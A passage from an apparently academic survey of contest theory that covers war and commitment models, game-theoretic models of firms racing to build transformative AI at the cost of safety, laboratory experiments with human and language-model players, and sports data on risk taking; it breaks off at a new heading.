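Suppose the territory is worth 1 per round and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. A rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance from the next round on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round. If it waits, it can hold at most the whole territory this round and 0.36 in each later round, because its stronger rival would then fight rather than accept less than 0.64. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking is worth 5.6 and waiting at most 4.24, so the declining state attacks. With a discount factor of 0.5, attacking is worth 1.12 and waiting up to 1.36, so it may prefer to wait. Greater weight on future rounds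 can make war more attractive here too, even though neither side spends anything on arms.

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, the rivals can be identical, and neither needs to fear decline. Their result is closer to another of Powell's arguments, in which deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower feared that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and he wondered whether the country might have a duty to strike first.

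But the two accounts treat the damage from war differently. In Powell's, war permanently destroys part of the resources, whereas in McBride and Skaperdas's it damages the prize for only one round. If the fight in their example also destroyed 30 in every later round, the critical probability would rise from one-third to one-half. If it destroyed 60 or more per round, as much as the two sides together spend on arms, war would not be worthwhile however long the future. A longer future is therefore most dangerous when the damage is repaired quickly and the victory lasts.

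Total elimination is also an extreme assumption. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise commitment-problem theories of war for failing to explain how fighting solves the problem when neither side is destroyed. Most defeated states survive, and the winner has to live with them. McBride and Skaperdas report that their result also holds in an earlier model where a side drops out only after losing a series of smaller conflicts. Elimination is more gradual in that model, but one side is still eliminated in the end.

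### A long future calms rivals only if the loser stays in the game

The table shows how a longer future affects a loser's willingness to accept defeat in the coin-toss example. It gives the cost a fight must exceed before the loser accepts, with the original discount factor of 0.9 and with 0.99, where the future counts for ten times as much.

| What happens after a loss | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
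|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides the next round | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The incumbent never loses | 2 | 20 |
| One loss ends the game with nothing | 5 | 50 |

A longer future raises the threshold only where the loser's disadvantage outlasts the current round. Patience can help when the coin is fair and fighting does lasting damage. If a fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the benefits of power, each side's expected share of the damage is 0.05 per round. When the discount factor is above 0.75, the discounted total exceeds 0.2 and the loser prefers to wait for the next toss.

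The same distinction applies to agreements to disarm. Suppose that McBride and Skaperdas's rivals promise to give up their arms and split the prize, 50 each. A side that secretly spends 30 on arms can seize the whole 100, leaving it with 70. If the victim survives and arms itself, both sides return to an armed peace worth 20 per round to each. Cheating then brings a single gain of 20 and a loss of 30 in every later round, so the threat of retaliation can keep both sides to the agreement when the continuation probability is at least 0.4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Axelrod studied.

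If cheating eliminates the victim, the cheater gains 20 now and 50 in every later round. Nobody is left to retaliate, and a longer future makes cheating more tempting.

The two groups of models therefore do not contradict each other, because the effect of patience depends on what happens to the loser. In the row for a permanent incumbent, the loser survives and receives something in every round but has no chance of winning, so a longer future makes rebellion more attractive. A loser accepts defeat only if it has a real prospect of holding power again.

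If an authority could enforce disarmament, neither of McBride and Skaperdas's rivals would need to eliminate the other to stop paying for arms. McBride and Skaperdas expect people who value the future to have more reason to build courts and similar institutions, because the savings last as long as the rivalry would have. But such institutions are expensive and slow to build, and a rival that can win permanently today may not wait for them.

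## Models of a race to transformative AI

In McBride and Skaperdas's model of war, the winner keeps the prize and never has to buy arms again, but in most models of an AI race, a careless victory ruins the winner too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of this idea, and later work builds on it.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

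Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The teams' enmity, e, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability and a little less caution can change who wins.

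Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

When µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose complete safety (s = 1). With five teams, s falls to 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

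Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
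| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about capabilities all raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, like the trailing contestant in the earlier example. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to cut its precautions until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. This happens when the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between them divided by enmity (e). If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

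These patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and weak teams seldom win against many rivals. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When skill and enmity both matter little, public information can be safer than private information.

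Teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. They also cannot lower the risk by spending more on safety research, since safety only slows them down.

### Why firms might race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

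When the number of firms exceeds a critical value, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose two firms are racing, success is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a disaster is worth −100 to each firm, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. Winning has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm's expected value is −60 if its rival wins, so it loses less by trying to win.

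*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also bears on caps. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and caution. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small field less safe. Che and Gale's perverse cap works differently, by making unequal rivals more equal.

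In the numerical example, dropping out doesn't change the danger. If dropping out led the remaining firm to slow down, cutting the chance of disaster to 30%, a firm that withdrew would expect −30, better than the −40 from winning the original race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to moving cautiously does lead its competitors to slow down, and the commitment can leave all of them better off.

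*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher case. Its players decide when to deploy a dangerous AI, and they all bear the loss if a catastrophe occurs. Because the loss is shared, it cancels out when players compare their options for when to deploy, so a larger loss does not lead anyone to delay. This result may not hold if one player's restraint can change what the others do.

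### Stopping when the rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other. Each advances its technology at the same speed until it chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. The risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

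A firm that continues for another moment raises its later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh use this tradeoff to bound how far the leading technology advances. The lower bound, which they call the monopolist's stopping point, is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it kept assuming that its rival would advance no further. Such a firm overestimates what it gains from another step, so if even this firm wants to stop, continuing cannot be worthwhile.

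In one example, market share depends on who has the better technology, and the danger grows as technology advances. With the example's parameter values, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of development time. If each firm kept half the market regardless of its technology, both limits would be about 1. Rivalry can therefore lead the firms to continue development more than three times as long before they stop.

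At the upper limit, a firm that stops knows its rival will see it stop. The rival then faces the same choice alone and prefers to stop too. If each firm can see what the other does and both understand the danger, they therefore do not need an outside enforcer or a later round in which to punish cheating.

The argument is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed yet, and the danger continues in the meantime, so each firm would rather stop second.

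In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing causes a disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 units on average to be detected. Even quite slow detection can prevent endless racing here because the profits from a safe future are so large that a small chance of a timely response justifies stopping. With fast detection, the firms overshoot the upper limit by an amount comparable to the average detection delay.

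Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, and that in the same example the odds that the rival is willing to stop are 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%. The outcome then depends on the delay in an unexpected way.

| Average time before a firm notices its rival's stop | What happens between two firms that are both willing to stop |
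|---|---|
| 3 units | They may both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 unit | They always race until disaster |
| A quarter of a unit | One may stop first and the other follow; the chance that neither ever stops is at most about 56% |

Cutting the monitoring delay from 3 units to 1 means a firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Both firms then wait for that proof, so they no longer stop simultaneously. Cutting the delay further makes it worthwhile to stop first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. Better monitoring can therefore make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer, but only when trust is low. At the longest delay in the table, stopping first is already worthwhile if each firm gives the other a 24% chance of being willing to stop.

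Irreversible stopping is a strong assumption for software developers, who could resume training. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let the firms pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms can choose to advance no faster than safety research does.

Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 4% a month if both raced, and safety research moves at half the top speed. Pacing then lowers profit growth from 4% to 2% a month, so two level firms prefer pacing together to racing forever if racing carries a risk of more than about 2% a month.

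Firms may not pace even if they both prefer to. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels either can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

In this model, unlike in McBride and Skaperdas's, patience encourages pacing because neither firm can remove the other. The only permanent event is a disaster that ruins both, so a longer future gives them more to lose.

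Models in which one side can disarm the other reach more pessimistic conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which both sabotage each other. Adding repeated play, "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse.

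### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

Racing firms have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

In his model, three labs start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

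Delay lets safety knowledge accumulate, which lowers the total risk, or cumulative hazard. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard falls by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the sensitivity of the prize to a head start (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the threshold is about 8.3% a month.

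If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the threshold would be only r, or 0.25%. No lab would then lose its place in the race by delaying, and the labs would together take into account all of the danger to themselves.

| What drives the labs | Share of computing power in capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and neglect of shared risk | 50% | 18 | 75% |
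| The prize only | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Neglect of shared risk only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither: a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first takes into account all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

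The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. So no single percentage measures how much the prize contributes. Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so neglect of shared risk becomes the larger cause.

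Gan's common rule nearly halts research by holding it to 0.06% of computing power. The labs finish in 69 months only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best common share of computing power for research would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the share the rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. If the prize is small enough compared with what a losing lab keeps, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up. This qualifies the more hopeful result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

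The two studies agree more closely about the effect of the number of firms. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. He gives each lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total. In the cases they examine, risk rises with the number of firms under either assumption.

Gan's other remedy is open publication. If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also raise the danger at every lab, so each would take the full danger into account. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan warns that in practice publication comes late and leaves out private work, and that foreign rivals can read it.

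Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' strength made a race more dangerous. Learning how strong a rival is doesn't make a team any stronger, but it tempts the leader to cut corners when the race is close. Published findings, by contrast, close the gap between rivals and remove the advantage of being first. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn only whether a rival has stopped. A transparency policy could have any of these effects, depending on what it made public.

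### How much of this result Gan puts in

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chooses κ to produce that share. As he acknowledges, the contest accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing threshold and the common-rule threshold largely because he attributes to it whatever the other motives leave unexplained. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on the assumed danger and on how quickly safety research reduces it.

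The probability of catastrophe at full speed is the most important of these inputs. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and neglect of shared risk already push labs beyond the assumed 50%, and the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the figure his model needs, but they show that the contest's large share rests on a disputed number. Gan also finds that takeoffs shorter than about 13 months don't fit, which is another sign that the calibration is fragile.

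A common rule slows the labs more than one lab's restraint does, and removing either motive slows them a good deal. Both results follow from how each motive enters the threshold, as long as delay makes the race safer. Only the directions of these effects hold up, and their sizes are illustrative.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Since the accord sets no limit on speed, each lab gains as much as before by going faster, and the race doesn't slow.

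Audits might still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

This verdict follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. In his model, an audit can change how much safety research a lab does, or how productive it is, but it cannot hold back an AI system. If an auditor's warning led a board to delay training, the accord could slow that lab. Gan says his model doesn't measure how well the monitoring would work.

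He also argues that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The labs in his model choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, and they sometimes pace themselves without any rule. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether developers can see one another's internal work soon enough to react. It also depends on whether people calculate as these models assume, which experimenters have tested in simulated AI races.

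### A loss that the winner shares

In the contest models used for sport, a reckless or wasteful rival may harm itself and its opponent, but the winner still gets the prize. In these AI models, a disaster destroys the winner's prize too, so every contestant has a selfish reason for caution. This is why two firms may stop without a referee. The incentive is weaker than it should be because each firm counts only its own loss.

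The disaster would also harm people outside the race, but the models give their losses little or no weight. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their own profits, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted society's losses. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined value, so the public might prefer an even slower pace. But his calculation also leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which could favour a faster one.

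These races can be dangerous without being decisive. In Gan's baseline, the winning lab ends up with four times the value of a losing lab, and the losers stay in business. Whether a real lead would be worth more than that, or would last, is a separate question, but the risk depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize made up three-quarters of the industry's final value instead of half, the labs would put everything they could into research and the risk would rise to 81%. If it made up a quarter, research would fall to about 8% of computing power and the risk to 49%. Shrinking the prize therefore lowers the risk in this model, but leaves it far above the 6% that a common rule achieves.

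## Laboratory experiments on contests, conflict and AI races

An experimenter can turn a contest model into a game, pay volunteers according to how well they do, and see whether they behave as the model predicts. The payments are small, but the experimenter can change one rule, such as the size of the prize or the chance of another round, and keep the others fixed.

### How much people overspend

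Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory version of Tullock's contest in 1989. Players competed in pairs for $8 and changed partners every period. The model predicts that each player will spend $2, but the players spent significantly more. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) compared 30 such experiments. Players significantly overspent in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72%. At that rate, two rivals predicted to spend half the value of the prize between them would spend 86% of it. In several experiments the average player lost money.

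Repetition doesn't seem to reduce overspending. Sheremeta's regression on the 30 averages found no significant difference in overspending based on whether the experiment lasted one period or many, or whether players kept the same opponent. With only 30 data points, from experiments that differ in many other ways, the regression could easily miss a moderate effect. Rivals who keep meeting can also learn to collude by spending less, which is one reason experimenters often reshuffle the pairs. But the result fits the earlier calculation in which ten contests for 10 used up as much as one contest for 100.

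Carryover between contests seems to matter more. In raffles that Deck and colleagues ran in Alabama, players overspent by about 39% when they started every raffle on equal terms, and by about 112% when the winner kept some tickets for the next one.

Overspending also rises with the number of rivals. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which groups of two, four or nine players competed for one prize. They spent 30%, 61% and 230% more than theory predicts. In total, two players spent about 65% of the prize, four spent about 121%, and nine spent almost three times the prize. In theory, total spending never exceeds the prize.

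Overspending is not universal. In rank-order tournaments like Lazear and Rosen's, average effort is usually close to the prediction. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, also concludes that most of the theory's directional predictions hold even where people overspend, including the prediction that players who fall behind become discouraged. The models are therefore better at predicting which of two formats will lead to more spending than how much people will spend in either, although the Alabama raffles show that they can also get the direction wrong.

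### A spending limit that should not have mattered

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. A confused player might pick any amount from zero to the limit, so a higher limit allows more expensive errors. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the model predicts that each player spends 22.5. Players spent 29.3 on average when the limit was 60 and 21.0 when it was 40.

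Both limits were well above 22.5, so in theory neither should have changed anything, but the lower one cut the group's total spending from 117 to 84. A cap can therefore reduce waste by ruling out the worst mistakes. However, Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report that across the 30 experiments overspending first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize.

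The spending limit in Sheremeta's experiment was also the amount of money each player had, and people with more money may spend more freely. The four players were identical, so the experiment does not test Che and Gale's warning that a cap can raise spending when rivals are unequal.

Some people also like winning for its own sake. After 30 periods of the contest, Sheremeta asked players how much they would spend to win a prize of zero and made it clear that they would have to pay. More than 40% spent something, and these players also tended to spend more when the prize was 120. Shrinking the prize should reduce spending in theory, but it doesn't remove this motive.

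### Sabotage

*A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) covers sabotage as well as effort. It cites an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) that supports Lazear's argument that wide pay gaps encourage sabotage. Players acting as employees chose how hard to work and how much to damage one another's output, and both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between the prizes. Sabotage fell when the instructions called it "sabotage", so some players were evidently responding to more than the payoffs.

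Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) used a real task and let workers judge the quality of one another's output. Competing for a prize raised effort only when workers could not mark each other down. When they could, they worked less because they expected unfair ratings. An organiser who cannot stop sabotage may therefore lose honest effort as well.

### Split or flip

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model of permanent victory on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They avoided words such as "war" and "peace" and asked each student in a pair to choose "split" or "flip". The payoffs matched the earlier numerical example, with a prize of 100 per round, a fee of 30 in place of arms spending, and a loss of 30 from a conflict.

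In each match, the two students chose once whether to split or flip, after learning the probability that each round would be followed by another. If both split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and earned nothing after that.

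| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Each row covers 384 choices. Settlement was much rarer than the choice to split because one flip was enough to start a conflict.

The jump between the first two rows appeared in all three sessions, whether students faced the probabilities in rising or falling order. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, although the expected gain from flipping rose from 15 points to 75. Students seem to have responded to whether the match might continue, but not much to how long it might last. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some of them disliked risk. Others took unfavorable risks, since more than a quarter of choices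 were to flip even when the match was certain to end and flipping lost 15 points on average.

Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both positive probabilities of another round than at zero, five never flipped and three always did. Afterwards, 52 students said that a higher chance of another round made them more likely to flip, and they could explain why.

Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, which McBride and Skaperdas used as a template, had the opposite result. He used the same three probabilities of another round and the same method of rotating partners, but his subjects played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated more when another round was more likely.

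The contrast fits the models, in which a longer future makes rivals less aggressive only if the loser can keep playing. Dal Bó's players could punish a cheat in the next round, while the loser of a flip could not retaliate.

This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. Dal Bó's players chose again in every round, whereas a pair that chose to split was committed for the rest of the match, so neither player had to trust the other afterward. A cleaner test would keep the split-or-flip game and change only whether the loser could return. Tingley's 2011 experiment on declining powers, in which players bargained in every period and paid nothing for arms, offers some further support. According to McBride and Skaperdas, a longer future made conflict more likely there too.

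Elimination in this experiment also lasted only until the end of the match. The loser then met a new partner on equal terms, and everyone started with enough points to make bankruptcy unlikely. The session as a whole was therefore a repeated, bounded contest, even though each match was decisive.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play in pairs as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". Of these, 340 completed the experiment.

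In every round, each player chose a safe move, which advanced their company by 1 step, or an unsafe one, which advanced it by 1.5. If both players chose the safe move, each earned 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player whose company had advanced further won 100 points, and tied players split them.

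Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback that would cost a winner all their points. This risk equaled the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to influence how often the player made unsafe moves, and to matter more at 90%. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% group, in which unsafe play was significantly more common.

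| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe moves observed from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher levels, a pair that always plays unsafe does far worse than a pair that always plays safe. But progress carries over in full from round to round, which makes even a single unsafe move very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player makes one unsafe move while all the other moves are safe. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize. A ninth of its moves were unsafe, so its risk of a setback is a ninth of the maximum, or 10%. It expects about 99 points instead of 59, while its rival is left with about 9. The rival can restore the tie by also making an unsafe move, but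 then either player can gain by making another.

The race has many rounds, but it is a single contest with one prize, more like a best-of-seven series than a league that starts again every year.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to one another. If a player's last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised by 80 to 90% the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later, though this link was weaker.

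The experiment gives only weak support, much weaker than the paper's title suggests, to the theory that players who fall behind gamble. After a round in which both players had moved safely, those who were further behind were more likely to make an unsafe move. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). But after a round in which the player had moved unsafely and the rival safely, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

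These patterns may not be causal either, because players' earlier moves were not random. Two reckless players would seem to respond to each other's unsafe moves even if neither was paying attention to the other. Every group also had a rival and a prize, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much unsafe play the race itself caused. A setback harmed only the winner, unlike the shared disasters in most models of AI races.

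### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

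People mainly responded to the rival's last move. GPT-5.4-nano almost matched the human average, but its choices followed no single factor closely. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe much less often than people did, but its choices depended on the rival's last move about as much as theirs did. GPT-5-nano responded mostly to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded mostly to the stated level of risk.

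People also varied more than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort all the races into groups with similar sequences of moves, and found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

People's play was also far from the theoretical benchmark, a model that Fernández Domingos and Han had built of a population in which players copy successful strategies. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model, 98% of moves are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 2% are unsafe when it is 90%. The human players made the same share of unsafe moves at both risk levels.

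Experimenters need to know whether a language model can follow a game before they interpret its moves as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Larger models may do better, but their moves alone cannot show that they understood the race.

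Pham and colleagues also described the company's executive in the prompt as anywhere from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to unsafe play. Results from simulations with language models may therefore reflect the prompt more than how companies would behave.

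Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The rate did not rise steadily with the number of players, contrary to the predictions of some AI-race models, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more rivals.

### What small stakes can show

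The final prize in the AI-race experiment was worth £2, and students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment earned about $32 on average. These experiments can show that changing a rule changes behaviour. The rise from 27% to 63% in choices to flip is good evidence of this because the same students faced every probability, in different orders. We can't use it to predict how often governments would choose war at similar odds. Larger stakes might make people calculate more carefully, or make them unwilling to gamble at all.

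The participants also differ from the people who run AI companies. One sample was drawn from students at a single university, and 44% of the players in the AI-race analysis were from South Africa. Executives have advisers, boards and years of experience, and may be more competitive than the average volunteer. Whether these differences would make them more cautious cannot be determined from either experiment.

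McBride and Skaperdas used neutral wording, so their students knew nothing about a war or an enemy. Hostility therefore cannot explain the students' choices, and the payoffs are the likely cause. But neutral wording also removes the moral reasons that might stop someone from attacking. Fernández Domingos and Han labelled the moves "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which may have discouraged some players from choosing the unsafe move, while the talk of supremacy may have encouraged others to choose it. The sabotage experiment suggests that such labels can affect choices.

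Neither AI-race experiment compares a race in which progress carries over with one that starts afresh each round. The experimenters could test this by replacing the prize of 100 with nine prizes of about 11, and resetting both progress and risk after every round. With a maximum risk of 60%, an unsafe move against a safe rival would then be worth about 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 if both played safe. In the original nine-round race, a single unsafe move against an otherwise safe rival is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 if both play safe. Resetting the race would turn a large gain from playing unsafe into a small loss, at least for players who calculate correctly. The experimenters would also need a version that reset progress but not risk, because resetting both puts the full 60% risk on a single move.

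## Sports data on risk taking, sabotage and collusion

Professional athletes compete for larger stakes than a laboratory can offer. In the 1990s, a single place in the sumo rankings was worth about $3,000 a year to a wrestler. Nearly all the contests below have referees, published rules and another round soon afterwards. The value of a single result varies a good deal, so researchers can check whether behaviour varies with it.

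### Crashes in motor racing

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They measured the prize gap as the average prize of the first 20 finishers minus the average prize of everyone behind them. It ranged from about $8,000 to more than $21,000. They used the number of caution laps as a sign of reckless driving. Drivers complete these laps slowly and without overtaking while crews clear debris from the track. A typical race had just under 40 caution laps.

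Across all 28 races, the prize gap was unrelated to the number of caution laps. Each extra $1,000 went with over 10% more caution laps only when the gap was unusually large, above about $14,000. Drivers' performance, measured by finishing position and race speed, improved as the gap widened, but only up to the average of about $11,400. The races with the largest gaps therefore seem to have had more accidents without better driving, much as wider pay gaps in the earlier sabotage example produced more sabotage and no more output.

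This evidence is thin. All but three races had gaps of $8,000 to $13,000, so the result for very large gaps comes from at most three races. That result also becomes much weaker when Becker and Huselid add the Daytona race, the richest of the season, which they had left out. They advise readers to treat the safety results very cautiously.

In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) used a longer record of the same sport, covering races from 1990 to 2003, to test whether drivers take more risks when many competitors are close enough to overtake them in the championship. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close behind them in the standings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect. Crowding from below mattered most when the order of the drivers changed little from race to race.

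The drivers who crashed more were defending a position, which differs from the usual picture of competitors taking desperate risks when they are behind. However, a crash record does not show who took the risk, and a driver with ambitious rivals close behind may crash because one of them hits him.

### Heavier weights when behind

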